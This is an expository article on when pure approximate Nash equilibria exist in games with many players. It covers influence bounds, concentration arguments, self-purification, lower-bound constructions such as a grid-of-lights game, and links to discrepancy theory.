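# Pure approximate equilibria in large games: when they exist and what that means for finding them

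## What is a pure approximate equilibrium, and why would anyone want one?

A pure approximate equilibrium is a nearly stable outcome of a situation in which people's choices affect one another. Each person makes one definite choice, and nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing their choice alone. The idea relaxes the Nash equilibrium, the central concept of game theory, which is the mathematical study of such situations. Many games have no exact equilibrium in definite choices, and the standard remedy is to let players choose at random. Economists have never been fully comfortable with that remedy, and computer scientists have another reason to prefer definite choices, because a list of them is simpler to search for and check.

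### Games, strategies and regret

A game consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff function for each player, which assigns a number to every combination of strategies. Each player prefers outcomes that give them a higher payoff. The players choose independently, without binding agreements. Throughout, n is the number of players and m is the number of strategies per player, and both are finite. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1 unless the text gives another range, since the payoffs of any finite game can be rescaled to fit.

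A pure strategy is a single choice. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over choices, such as "left with probability 0.7, right with probability 0.3". Players randomize independently and care about their expected payoff. A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player.

A player's regret at a profile is the most she could gain by switching strategy alone while the others stay put. If a is a profile of pure strategies, uᵢ(a) is player i's payoff there, and uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) is her payoff when she plays x and everyone else keeps to a, then

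regretᵢ(a) = max over x of uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a).

A pure ε-equilibrium is a profile of pure strategies in which every player's regret is at most ε. With ε = 0 it is a pure Nash equilibrium. Suppose a player earns 0.70 and her best alternative would earn her 0.73. Her regret is the difference, 0.03, so the profile is not a pure Nash equilibrium, but it is a pure 0.05-equilibrium if nobody else's regret exceeds 0.05. The same definitions apply to mixed strategies, with expected payoffs in place of payoffs, so a mixed equilibrium is a profile of mixed strategies in which no player can raise her expected payoff by changing only her own strategy.

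### Nash's theorem

John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one mixed equilibrium, first in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (1950) and then, with a better proof, in *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951).

The later proof uses a procedure that adjusts any mixed profile. For each player, the procedure calculates how much each pure strategy would improve on her current expected payoff, counting zero if it would not. It adds that amount to the strategy's probability, then rescales her probabilities so that they sum to one. The result is also a mixed profile, and it depends continuously on the original, meaning that a small change in the input makes a small change in the output. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem therefore implies that the procedure leaves some profile unchanged.

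That profile is an equilibrium. The least profitable pure strategy a player uses there earns at most her average payoff, so it receives no extra weight. If any other strategy had received extra weight, rescaling would have reduced the least profitable one's share. The shares did not change, so no strategy received extra weight, which means that no pure strategy would earn her more than she already earns.

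The argument does not guarantee a pure equilibrium. Brouwer's theorem needs a space without gaps, and mixed profiles form one because probabilities can vary smoothly. Pure profiles are only the corners of that space, and the fixed point may lie elsewhere in it.

The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies in it. So when a player mixes in equilibrium, every pure strategy she uses must give her the same payoff, the highest she can get. Otherwise she would gain by moving weight from worse strategies to better ones.

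### Matching pennies

In the standard example of a game with no pure equilibrium, two players each show one side of a coin. One player, the matcher, wins if the sides agree, and the other, the mismatcher, wins if they differ. The winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1.

| Matcher shows | Mismatcher shows | Matcher's payoff | Mismatcher's payoff | Who gains by switching | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
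| heads | heads | +1 | −1 | mismatcher | 2 |
| heads | tails | −1 | +1 | matcher | 2 |
| tails | heads | −1 | +1 | matcher | 2 |
| tails | tails | +1 | −1 | mismatcher | 2 |

In every pure profile, the loser could have gained 2 by switching actions. So the game has no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 2, and every profile is one when ε is 2 or more, as Pradelski and Tarbush (2026) point out in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*. If payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the threshold becomes 1, which is the largest regret possible on that scale, so no game is further from having a pure equilibrium.

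If one player tosses a fair coin, the other expects ½·(+1) + ½·(−1) = 0 whether they show heads or tails. So when both toss fair coins, neither can do better by changing strategy, and the pair is an exact mixed equilibrium. It is also the only one, because if the matcher favoured heads, the mismatcher would always show tails, and the matcher would then want to show tails too.

Neither player can gain by switching before the coins land, but once both see the result, one of them has a regret of 2. In a pure ε-equilibrium, every player could learn everyone else's choice and still gain at most ε by switching.

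### Do people play mixed strategies?

An old complaint about mixed equilibria is that people rarely make decisions at random. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that theorists define a strategy in one way and use it in another, including in games with mixed strategies. Azrieli and Shmaya (2011), in *Lipschitz Games*, cite him on people's reluctance to randomize and say this is why theorists have long looked for classes of games with pure equilibria.

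Players do sometimes randomise, as when poker players bluff, tax authorities audit, or some shops offer discounts at random. In *Lecture 14* of a Princeton course, Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) accept these examples but doubt that mixed equilibrium describes them. A tax authority randomises to deter evasion, so it wants taxpayers to know the odds and cares what the odds are, whereas a player who mixes in equilibrium is indifferent between one set of odds and another. Osborne and Rubinstein also suggest that a child playing matching pennies is guessing what the other child will do or trying to mislead her, and neither is much like consulting a random device.

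The indifference causes a further problem, which seems to me the more serious of the two.

If the mismatcher shows heads half the time, the matcher earns 0 on average whatever she does. But if she shows heads six times in ten, the mismatcher can show tails every time and earn an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. The equilibrium therefore requires both players to keep to fifty-fifty, though neither gains by doing so. In *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, John Harsanyi observed that a player who mixes always has infinitely many other best replies, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable.

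Nash gave an answer in his unpublished doctoral thesis, in a passage that the economist Jörgen Weibull quoted at the same seminar. Nash reads a mixture as shares of a population. Each position in the game has a large population, so matching pennies has many matchers and many mismatchers. In each round, one randomly drawn person from each population plays. Nobody randomises, and nobody needs to understand the game. People only notice which pure strategies have done well and use those. If the shares using each strategy settle down, only best replies remain in use, which is exactly the condition for a mixed equilibrium. In matching pennies, half the matchers would always show heads and half would always show tails.

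How well this reading works depends on how people learn. Weibull showed that if people move towards strategies that do better than average, including ones that nobody currently uses, then any state in which the shares stop moving is a Nash equilibrium. If they only copy what others already do, the shares can stop moving while everyone overlooks a better strategy. The reading also concerns averages over many plays, so it doesn't predict what any particular pair will do. Whenever two people play matching pennies, one of them will wish she had chosen differently.

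Harsanyi defended mixed equilibria in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs* (1973). He supposed that each player's payoffs vary slightly at random and that only she sees her own variation. She then usually has one strictly best choice and makes it, but her choice looks random to the other players because they can't see how her payoffs have varied. Harsanyi proved that almost any mixed equilibrium is the limit of pure equilibria of these disturbed games as the disturbances shrink to zero.

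For example, suppose each player in matching pennies gets a private bonus for showing heads, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.1. In equilibrium, the matcher shows heads when her bonus exceeds about 0.0487, and the mismatcher when his exceeds about 0.0512, so she shows heads about 51.3% of the time and he about 48.8%. At those frequencies, the matcher loses 0.0487 on average, before the bonus, by showing heads instead of tails, so she shows heads only when her bonus is larger than that. If the largest bonus is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the private bonuses lead to frequencies of 50.1% and 49.9%, even though neither player aims for an even split.

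This deals with the indifference but adds private information to the game. A later paper, *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, combines Harsanyi's approach with the older idea that players mix to conceal their plans. In that paper, the private information is each player's estimate of the chance that her opponent will find out her mixed strategy, and here too almost every kind of player has a strictly best choice.

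On another reading, a mixture describes what the other players believe about someone who in fact makes one definite choice. Osborne and Rubinstein note that this predicts only that each player chooses a best reply to the shared beliefs. In matching pennies, both choices are best replies to those beliefs, so the prediction rules out neither.

Harsanyi's theorem is easy to confuse with the results on large games, because both are called purification. His theorem changes the game by adding private information, and the pure strategies it yields are rules for responding to that information. This makes the players' behaviour definite but does not make the outcome stable. In the example with bonuses, each round still ends with a loser who could have gained nearly 2 by playing differently. The results on large games need no private information and do not change the payoffs. They yield one definite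 choice for each player in the original game, such that every player's regret is small.

### Why a small ε is tolerable

Those results concern approximate equilibria, so their usefulness depends on whether the tolerance ε is reasonable. One justification for allowing it is that payoff functions usually omit the drawbacks of switching strategies, such as the time it takes to look into alternatives, the fee for leaving a contract, or the trouble of learning a new route. If these drawbacks lower the payoff from any switch by at least ε, then a pure ε-equilibrium is an exact equilibrium once the payoffs include them.

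Pradelski and Tarbush also motivate approximate equilibria with research on bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited time and knowledge. People tend to stick with what they already do, and they notice large differences but ignore slight ones. Suppose a payoff of 0 stands for an hour's commute and 1 for no commute. A regret of 0.02 is then 72 seconds, which few drivers would notice, let alone change their habits to save.

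How much a tolerance of 0.02 matters depends on the payoff scale. If 0 stands for a rare disaster and all the everyday outcomes lie between 0.98 and 1, then a tolerance of 0.02 covers every difference people ordinarily care about. Matching pennies has no pure approximate equilibrium at any modest tolerance.

### Many players, influence and anonymity

Like matching pennies, a game with many players can lack a pure approximate equilibrium. Suppose 1,000 people form 500 pairs, and each pair plays matching pennies with payoffs of 0 and 1. In every pure profile, 500 players lose, and each has a regret of 1. The same construction works for any even number of players, and for an odd number we can add a player whose payoff never changes. Azrieli and Shmaya build subtler games, in which every player faces half of the population at once, and these also have no pure ε-equilibrium when ε is small.

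In the game of pairs, one person still decides another's whole payoff. The influence bound, δ, is the largest change one player can cause in another's payoff by switching strategy while everyone else's strategy stays fixed. Azrieli and Shmaya call it the Lipschitz constant of the game. For the 500 pairs, δ is 1, the largest possible value, and it would be 1 for any number of pairs.

The usual contrast is a game in which drivers choose among roads. Suppose there are 1,000 drivers and three equally good roads, and each driver's payoff is 1 minus the share of all drivers who take her road. When another driver joins or leaves her road, her payoff changes by 1/1,000, so δ is 0.001, and it shrinks as the number of drivers grows. This game also has an exact pure equilibrium. If 334 drivers take one road and 333 take each of the others, nobody gains by moving.

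The road game is also anonymous, meaning that a driver's payoff depends on her own road and on how many others choose each road, not on who they are. Anonymity and small influence often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If each person's payoff depends on the average behaviour of her own several hundred acquaintances, each acquaintance has little influence on her, but the game is not anonymous because strangers don't affect her payoff. A majority vote among 1,001 people is anonymous, but one person's influence can be large. When the other 1,000 are evenly split, one person changing her vote can take another voter's payoff from 1 to 0.

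## Why must one exist when no player much affects another?

If each player's influence on the others is small enough, some pure profile leaves everyone with little regret. Different proofs need different bounds on that influence. A very short proof works when all the other players together can barely change anyone's payoff. Azrieli and Shmaya's theorem also covers games in which the others together can change a player's payoff a great deal, provided each of them alone can change it only a little. Its proof picks the pure profile from those that a mixed equilibrium plays with positive probability.

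### When the others barely matter

For any pure profile a, let a\* be a profile in which every player plays a best reply to a. If δ is at most ε/2n, then a\* is a pure ε-equilibrium.

To see why, compare a player's payoffs before and after the switch. At most n − 1 opponents have changed strategy, and each change moves her payoff by at most δ. So for any strategy x that she might consider,

uᵢ(x, a\*₋ᵢ) ≤ uᵢ(x, a₋ᵢ) + (n − 1)δ

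≤ uᵢ(a\*ᵢ, a₋ᵢ) + (n − 1)δ

≤ uᵢ(a\*ᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ) + 2(n − 1)δ

< uᵢ(a\*ᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ) + ε.

The middle step holds because a\*ᵢ is her best reply to a. The steps on either side of it each add (n − 1)δ, because switching the other players between a and a\* changes her payoff by at most that much. So no other strategy can beat the one she has by as much as ε.

The argument works for any number of strategies, but only if the players hardly interact. In the road game with 1,000 drivers, δ is only 0.001, yet the other drivers together can lower a driver's payoff from 1 to almost 0. Suppose everyone starts on the same road. Either empty road is a best reply, but if all 1,000 drivers choose the same one, they recreate the jam and each has a regret of 0.999. In general, when δ = 1/n the argument guarantees only ε = 2, which is useless because no regret exceeds 1.

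### Drawing one strategy for each player

The jam forms because everyone moves in the same direction. If the players instead choose independently and at random, their effects on any one person mostly cancel, and far more influence becomes tolerable. Azrieli and Shmaya proved that a game has a pure ε-equilibrium whenever

δ ≤ ε / √(8n log(2mn)),

where log is the natural logarithm. With two strategies, 10,000 players and ε = 0.1, this allows a δ of about 0.00011, some 22 times what the easy argument allows. With a million players, it allows 181 times as much.

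The proof starts from a mixed equilibrium, which exists by Nash's theorem. Each player independently draws one pure strategy from her mixture. For any player and any of her strategies h, the payoff from h depends on the opponents' draws, and the proof must bound how far it can differ from its expected value.

Suppose the opponents reveal their draws one at a time, and she updates her expected payoff from h after each. Each draw changes her expectation by at most δ, and the possible changes average to zero. Once every opponent has revealed a draw, her expectation equals her actual payoff. The gap between her initial expectation and her actual payoff is therefore the sum of these n − 1 changes. The gap could reach (n − 1)δ if every change went the same way, but increases and decreases usually cancel enough to keep it to around √n·δ or less. For the same reason, 10,000 tosses of a fair coin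 usually give a number of heads within a hundred or so of 5,000.

Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure: a function of many independent inputs stays near its average if no single input can change it much. Azrieli and Shmaya take the exact bound from a book by Michel Ledoux. The chance that the payoff lands r or more away from its expected value is at most

2 · exp(−r² / (2(n − 1)δ²)).

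With r = ε/2 and δ at the largest value the theorem allows, the exponent becomes −log(2mn) · n/(n − 1), so the chance is less than 2/(2mn) = 1/(mn).

There are mn combinations of a player and a strategy, each with its own payoff. The chance that at least one of these payoffs is more than ε/2 from its expected value is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the events are dependent, and that sum is less than 1. So there is a positive chance that no payoff is that far off, which means at least one possible draw, a\*, puts every payoff of every player within ε/2 of its expected value.

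This a\* is a pure ε-equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, a player uses only strategies with the highest expected payoff, so no alternative has a higher expected payoff than the one she drew. Against the other players' actual draws, an alternative's payoff is at most ε/2 above its expected value and her own strategy's is at most ε/2 below, so her regret is at most ε.

The formula depends on m because the draw must keep the payoff of every strategy near its expected value, including strategies that nobody uses. Since m appears inside a logarithm, doubling it changes the bound on δ only slightly, though the guarantee no longer holds for extremely large strategy sets. δ cannot be much larger than the formula allows, because some games with δ of order 1/√n have no pure ε-equilibrium for small ε.

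When δ = 1/n and each player has two strategies, the theorem gives ε ≈ 0.092 for 10,000 players and ε ≈ 0.011 for a million. As shares of an hour's commute, those are about five and a half minutes and 40 seconds. For 100 players ε is 0.69, which is too large to guarantee much, and below 41 players it exceeds 1. Colin McDiarmid's sharper concentration inequality halves all these figures without changing the argument.

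### Nash's theorem in return

The easy argument needs no fixed-point theorem, but this proof uses Nash's theorem, which relies on Brouwer's. Azrieli and Shmaya show that their theorem implies Nash's with only elementary extra steps, so a more elementary proof of their theorem would also give a more elementary proof of Nash's.

We can replace each player in any finite game with L copies. Each copy chooses one strategy and earns its average payoff over every combination of one copy of each other player. A copy therefore has 1/L of the original player's influence. The theorem's limit on δ falls more slowly, at a rate of roughly 1/√L, so for large L the game of copies has a pure ε-equilibrium.

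The shares of each group that choose each strategy give the original player a mixed strategy, and together these strategies form a mixed ε-equilibrium of the original game. Repeating this with ever smaller ε and taking a limit gives an exact mixed equilibrium. This proof uses Nash's interpretation of mixed strategies as shares of a population.

### Self-purification

The proof needs only one successful draw, but a slightly larger ε makes nearly every draw succeed. With 10,000 players, two strategies and δ = 1/n, raising ε from 0.092 to 0.12 lowers the bound on the chance of failure from 1 to less than 1 in 1,600. Ehud Kalai, an economist at Northwestern University, called this self-purification, because the players turn the mixed equilibrium into a pure approximate one by playing it.

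*Structural Robustness of Large Games* (Kalai, 2006) illustrates this with what amounts to the game of copies for matching pennies. Each of k men and k women shows heads or tails. A man's payoff is the share of women whose choice he matches, and a woman's is the share of men whose choice she fails to match. For any k, it is a mixed equilibrium for everyone to toss a fair coin. With k = 1, the loser has a regret of 1. With k = 5,000, the share of heads in each group is almost always close to a half, so heads and tails earn nearly the same. The chance that any player has a regret above 0.05 is less than 1%.

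Earlier work on large games constructed pure equilibria. David Schmeidler proved in 1973 that they exist in games with a continuum of anonymous players, an infinite population in which no individual has any weight. Wooders, Cartwright and Selten (2001) showed how to build a pure ε-equilibrium from any mixed equilibrium in a class of games with finitely many players. In their main result, most players also choose the same strategy as others with similar attributes. Kalai points out that self-purification makes construction unnecessary, because playing the mixed equilibrium already produces pure approximate equilibria.

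To find a pure equilibrium by following the existence proof, one must first have a mixed equilibrium, and the proof gives no method for finding one. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2021) notes that there is no obvious natural way to compute the pure equilibrium either. *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* (2022) identifies a computational obstacle that remains even when the game has a short description.

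Sometimes the mixture comes from an idealised version of the game with a continuum of players. In *The equilibrium properties of obvious strategy profiles in games with many players*, Chen, Wu and Xu (2024) let each player use the randomised strategy she would use in a symmetric equilibrium of that idealised game. They prove, under a continuity assumption, that the resulting pure profile is an approximate equilibrium with probability tending to 1 as the number of players grows.

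In the road game, the idealised equilibrium puts a third of the drivers on each road, so each of the 1,000 drivers picks a road at random. On average, the busiest road then has about 31 more drivers than the quietest, and the largest regret is about 0.03, or less than two minutes of an hour's commute. The theorem guarantees only a regret of at most 0.26, because its bound must hold for every game with the same n, m and δ.

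### From anonymous players to small influence

Kalai was originally interested in whether equilibria are robust to changes in how a game is played. Game theorists usually assume that everyone moves at once, but people may move in turn, watch one another, talk or change their minds. In *Large Robust Games*, Kalai (2004) proved that when there are many players and payoffs depend on others only through aggregate behaviour, the equilibria of the simultaneous game survive all such changes.

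His example is a choice between two computers. Each person privately prefers one of them, with either preference equally likely. Each person earns 0.1 for choosing her favourite, plus 0.9 times the share of others whose choice she matches. Everyone choosing their favourite is an equilibrium when all choose at once. But if there are only two people and they choose in turn, the second does better to copy the first when their tastes differ, because matching earns her 0.9 and choosing her favourite earns only 0.1. In a large population, someone who sees a few early choices still expects the final split to be nearly even, so she chooses her favourite.

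The proof relies on players being unlikely to gain much by changing their choices in hindsight. Kalai (2001), in *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games*, considers games in which players may have private information, such as which computer they prefer. He assumes that there are finitely many strategies and kinds of player, that players' private information is independent, and that payoffs change only slightly when the proportions of players making each choice change slightly. Then for every ε > 0 there are constants A and B, with B < 1, such that in any equilibrium with n players, the probability that some player could gain more than ε by revising her choice afterwards is at most A·Bⁿ.

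The exponential rate matters for robustness. Let ρ be the probability that some player has regret above ε. Kalai's 2002 draft of *Large Robust Games* shows that in any sequential version of the game, the probability that some player ever sees a gain above ε + ζ is at most nρ/ζ, for any positive ζ. This bound goes to zero as n grows because ρ falls exponentially, which outweighs the factor n. If ρ fell slowly, the bound might not shrink at all.

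Kalai's proof relies heavily on anonymity. Each player's payoff depends on the others only through a fixed, finite list of proportions, such as the share of people who prefer one computer and choose it. The law of large numbers keeps each proportion near its expected value, and because payoffs are continuous in these proportions, they stay near their expected values too.

Kalai's conclusion requires both continuity and independence. He describes a game in which one expert learns which of two computers is better, and everyone else earns 1 for choosing the better one and 0 otherwise. Tossing a coin is an equilibrium strategy for the others. However many people play, about half of them will wish they had followed the expert, because one person's information decides everyone's payoff and so the uncertainty does not average out.

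Shared information causes a similar failure even when no individual matters much. Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), in their survey *Large Games*, imagine an evening when a television programme is equally likely to be good or bad. About two thirds of people learn which it is, and they go out only if it is bad. The rest don't care about the programme. They earn 0.5 if they stay home and 1 minus the share of others who are out if they go out. If the programme is bad, at least about two thirds of people are out, so going out earns the rest at most about a third. If it is good, at least about two thirds stay home, so going out earns at least about two thirds. Whatever one of them chooses, she has a regret of about 1/6 or more in one of the two cases.

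Later papers relaxed Kalai's remaining assumptions. *Ex-post stability of Bayes–Nash equilibria of large games* (Carmona and Podczeck, 2012) allowed infinitely many strategies and kinds of player but kept payoffs anonymous. *Stability in large Bayesian games with heterogeneous players* (Deb and Kalai, 2015) dropped anonymity. According to Azrieli and Shmaya, an earlier version of Deb and Kalai's result already implied that pure ε-equilibria exist when δ is of order 1/n, and specialists knew informally that Kalai's argument relied only on continuity.

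Azrieli and Shmaya added an explicit condition on n, m and δ, which permits much more influence than 1/n when there are many players, and proved that this condition is close to the best possible. They apply concentration directly to each player's payoff instead of to proportions in the population, so it doesn't matter whose choices affect whom.

### Games on networks

Without the anonymity requirement, games can have people respond to their own neighbours. Gradwohl and Kalai use a game about staying home during a pandemic. A person earns h at home and 1 − p if she goes out, where p is the share of other people who are out. In the network version, p is the share of her neighbours who are out. Everyone going out with probability 1 − h is an equilibrium, because each person then expects a share 1 − h of her neighbours to be out and so expects to earn h either way.

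When players have few neighbours, drawing each player's action at random from this equilibrium does not reliably produce a pure ε-equilibrium. Let h be 0.5, and suppose a million people have ten neighbours each. On average, about 490 of them will go out and find all ten neighbours out too, earning 0 when they could have had 0.5. Most people will have much smaller regrets, but a pure ε-equilibrium requires every player's regret to be at most ε.

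With d neighbours, one neighbour's influence is 1/d. For a million players, two strategies and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 110,000 neighbours each. This is more than necessary, because the theorem covers games in which every player can have an influence of δ on every other, whereas here only the d neighbours have any. If we count only their draws in the proof, about 12,200 neighbours are enough. That number grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a billion players would need about 17,700 neighbours each. For someone with 500 acquaintances in a population of a million, the argument guarantees an ε of about 0.49, which is too weak to be much use.

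### Influence on what?

The condition on δ is stricter than it needs to be. Suppose we add an official to the road game who decides whether to pay every driver a bonus of 0.5. The influence bound rises from 0.001 to 0.5, far beyond what the theorem allows. But the bonus is the same on every road, so it doesn't change any driver's regret.

Regret depends only on differences between a player's payoffs from her own strategies. Azrieli and Shmaya, who credit this observation to the economist Roger Myerson, therefore define η as the most that one player's switch can change such a difference for another player. Kalai's 2001 draft had already measured dependence between players this way. η is at most 2δ and can be far smaller than δ. In the road game η is 0.002, because a driver who changes roads makes one road slightly better and another slightly worse. The official's bonus does not change η.

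The theorem holds with η in place of δ. To prove this, we fix any reference strategy for each player and subtract from her payoff what that strategy would have earned against the same opponents. This amount doesn't depend on her own choice, so every regret stays the same. Each payoff in the new game is the difference between two payoffs in the original, so the influence bound is at most η and the original theorem applies.

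The same subtraction does not help with a game in which everyone wants to match one person's choice. If that person switches, the advantage of one option over the other changes from +1 to −1 for everyone else, so η is 2.

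## How much influence, and how many strategies, can the guarantee bear?

When every player has two strategies, the guarantee holds for influence up to order 1/√(n log n), and it could not hold for influence much larger than that. Azrieli and Shmaya proved that for every large enough even n, some n-player game with two strategies per player, payoffs between −1 and 1 and influence δ = 60/√n has no pure 1/3-equilibrium.

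### A grid of lights

One game is played on a k-by-k grid of lights, some on and some off. Each row and each column has a switch that flips all its lights. One player controls each switch and chooses whether to flip it, so there are n = 2k players. Row players want the lights in their own rows on, while column players want the lights in their own columns off.

The grid comes from an older puzzle in which one person sets the lights and another flips switches to leave as few on as possible. According to *Geometric Variants of the Gale–Berlekamp Switching Game* (2024), Edwyn Berlekamp built a ten-by-ten version at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the late 1960s.

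In Azrieli and Shmaya's game, each light that is on adds a small amount p to its row player's payoff and subtracts p from its column player's. Each light that is off does the reverse. With a single light, the game is matching pennies. In a larger grid, each row player plays matching pennies against every column player, but must use the same switch setting against all of them.

Even in a two-by-two grid of lights, whether a pure Nash equilibrium exists depends on how the lights start. Every switch flips two lights, so if three start on, the number on stays odd. When three are on, some column has both lights on, and its player wants to flip them. When one is on, some row has both lights off, and its player wants to flip them. So this game has no pure Nash equilibrium. If all four start on, the players can reach a pattern with one light on in every row and column, where nobody gains by flipping.

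For the large game, Azrieli and Shmaya set p = 20/√k. A row player with every light on would earn 20√k, so they cut payoffs off at 1 and −1. A column player who flips his switch changes one light in each row, which moves each row player's payoff by at most 2p = 40/√k, or about 57/√n since k = n/2. The same bound holds for a row player's effect on each column player.

### Why no setting satisfies everyone

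A column's imbalance is the difference between how many of its lights are on and how many are off. If it is more than √k/20, the column player's payoff before the cut-off is either more than 1 or less than −1, depending on his switch. Azrieli and Shmaya show that for some starting grid, more than a third of the columns have an imbalance this large whatever the row players do.

The proof chooses the grid at random, with a fair coin toss for each light. Whatever fixed choices the row players make, each column still consists of k fair coin tosses, because flipping a fair coin's result leaves it fair. The imbalance of such a column is typically around √k, and for large k the chance that it is √k/20 or less is below 1/25. For the claim to fail, at least two thirds of the columns would have to be that well balanced. The columns are independent, so the chance of this is below e^(−0.78k), which is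 less than 1/2ᵏ. The row players have only 2ᵏ possible combinations of choices, so the chance that any of them makes the claim fail is less than 1. Some grid therefore works against all of them.

Alon and Spencer's textbook on probabilistic proofs uses random switches to show that people can unbalance any grid, whereas the proof here uses a random grid and shows that nobody can balance it.

Suppose the game is played on such a grid and every column player's regret is at most 1/3. Flipping a switch reverses the sign of its player's payoff, so a player who earns −v would gain 2v by flipping. Every column player must therefore earn at least −1/6. More than k/3 of them have badly unbalanced columns, and these must earn 1, since the alternative is −1. Before the cut-off, the column players together then earn more than

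k/3 − (2k/3)·(1/6) = 2k/9.

Every light adds p to one player's payoff and subtracts p from another's, so before the cut-off the payoffs sum to zero. The k row players' payoffs therefore total less than −2k/9. At least one row player gets less than −2/9 and would gain more than 4/9 by flipping, so the profile is not a 1/3-equilibrium.

Everyone tossing a fair coin is still a mixed equilibrium of this game, but the tosses do not produce a pure approximate equilibrium. Each player's influence is large enough that the usual unevenness of coin tosses, around √k lights in a column, matters a great deal.

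### The logarithm that remains

Multiplying every payoff by the same number multiplies regrets and influence by that number. The lights game therefore gives, for any ε up to 1/3, a game with δ = 180ε/√n and no pure ε-equilibrium. The theorem guarantees one when δ is at most ε/√(8n log(4n)). With a million players, these two values of δ differ by a factor of about 2,000. The logarithm accounts for a factor of about 4, and the rest comes from loose constants in the two proofs. Those constants stay fixed as n grows, so the two results agree on how δ scales with n except for the logarithm.

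Nobody appears to have removed it for general games. *Lower Bounds for the Query Complexity of Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* and *PPAD-Complete Pure Approximate Nash Equilibria in Lipschitz Games* both restate the 2013 condition unchanged, and Gradwohl and Kalai report no improvement in their survey.

The logarithm enters the proof because one random draw has to work for all n players. Most players' payoffs are close to their expected values, but the unluckiest player's payoff can be further off by a factor of about √(log n). A carefully chosen profile might do better than a random one, and a branch of mathematics called discrepancy theory studies when this is possible. Arieli and Babichenko (2017) connected discrepancy theory to game theory in *Simple approximate equilibria in games with many players*.

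In a typical discrepancy theory problem, there are k people and k overlapping groups of them, and the aim is to divide the people into two camps so that every group splits almost evenly. If each person chooses a camp by tossing a coin, the worst group is typically out of balance by roughly √(k log k). Joel Spencer proved in 1985 that some division leaves every group out of balance by at most 6√k, without the logarithmic factor.

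In a lights game, the size of a column's imbalance depends only on the rows' switches, and the size of a row's only on the columns' switches. So applying Spencer's theorem once to each side gives a setting in which every row and column is out of balance by at most a fixed multiple of √k. Everyone's payoff, and so everyone's regret, is then within a fixed multiple of p√k of zero. Every lights game therefore has a pure ε-equilibrium once δ is below some fixed multiple of ε/√n, and no other arrangement of the lights can narrow the gap.

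Known extensions of Spencer's theorem give the same result for every polymatrix game with two strategies per player. In a polymatrix game, a player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each opponent. So a game with two strategies per player that shows the logarithm is necessary would need payoffs that depend on combinations of opponents' choices.

A recent result goes further when each player has a limited number of neighbours. The Komlós conjecture states that, in any collection of vectors of length at most 1, each vector can be given a plus or minus sign so that every coordinate of their sum stays within a fixed constant of zero, however many vectors and coordinates there are. Hollom (2026), in *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly*, reports that a flurry of AI developments has solved it, and explains an elementary proof by Karingula and Lovett.

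In the network version of the game about staying home, suppose everyone has d neighbours. Each person's choice counts in d neighbourhoods, with weight 1/d in each. The Komlós result implies that there is a pure profile in which the share of neighbours who are out is within a constant over √d of its expected value, in every neighbourhood at once. The number of neighbours needed for a pure ε-equilibrium therefore does not depend on the size of the population, whereas the number needed for the concentration argument grows slowly with it. For a population of a million or a billion, the size of the constant determines which argument requires fewer neighbours.

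### More strategies

Because m appears only inside the logarithm, the guarantee tolerates quite large strategy sets. With 10,000 players and ε = 0.1, it allows the following influence:

| Strategies per player | Largest δ the theorem allows |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000109 |
| 10,000 | 0.000081 |
| 100 million | 0.000066 |

If m is a fixed power of n, then log(2mn) is only a constant multiple of log n, so the allowed influence is still of order 1/√(n log n).

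Concentration helps less when strategy sets are exponentially large. With m = 2^(n/2), ln m is about 0.35n, and the theorem allows δ up to roughly 0.6ε/n. The easy argument, in which everyone plays a best reply to an arbitrary profile, allows 0.5ε/n for any number of strategies, so concentration gains only about a fifth. Beyond roughly 2^(0.72n) strategies, the easy bound is better.

No proof could do much better, because Azrieli and Shmaya construct a game with 2^(n/2) strategies per player and δ = 1/n that has no pure 1/8-equilibrium. As in the lights game, there are k row players and k column players, but now each player has a separate coin for every opponent. A strategy is a list of k choices of heads or tails, so there are 2ᵏ = 2^(n/2) strategies. For each pair, the row player gains 1/(4k) if their coins match and loses 1/(4k) if they don't, and the column player gets the opposite. When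 one opponent changes strategy, only one of the coins a player faces can change, so her payoff changes by at most 2/(4k) = 1/n.

Whatever pure choices the others make, a player can set all her coins correctly and earn k/(4k) = 1/4. So in a pure 1/8-equilibrium every player would earn at least 1/8, which is impossible because the payoffs sum to zero.

The average regret is exactly 1/4 in every pure profile, half the distance between the lowest and highest possible payoffs. The random draw fails here because each player has so many alternative strategies. If 10,000 players all toss fair coins, any one strategy chosen in advance usually earns within about 0.004 of zero. But among a player's 2^5,000 strategies, one always makes the right choice against every opponent, and it earns 0.25.

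Between one coin for everybody and one coin for each opponent lies a range of other games. Divide each side into b equal teams, and give every player b coins, one for each opposing team, so that m = 2ᵇ. Each pair of opposing teams then plays on its own grid of lights, with k/b rows and k/b columns. If the teams are large enough, there are grids on which more than a third of the columns have an imbalance above √(k/b)/20 whatever the rows do. Each column player takes part in b grids, and a count across them shows that more than a fifth of the column players have such an imbalance in at least a sixth of their grids. By setting each coin well, any of these players can earn at least

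p · (b/6) · √(k/b)/20 = p√(bk)/120.

Setting p = 120/√(bk) makes this equal to 1. If we cut payoffs off at 1 and −1 and add them up as in the lights game, the resulting game has no pure 1/10-equilibrium. The influence is 2p, or about 340/√(n log₂ m).

When m is at least n, this matches the theorem's condition up to a constant factor, because log(2mn) is then at most about three times log m. For example, if each player has as many strategies as there are players, the largest influence that guarantees a pure approximate equilibrium is of order 1/√(n log n). The question is still open for games with few strategies per player.

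### Strategies on a continuous scale

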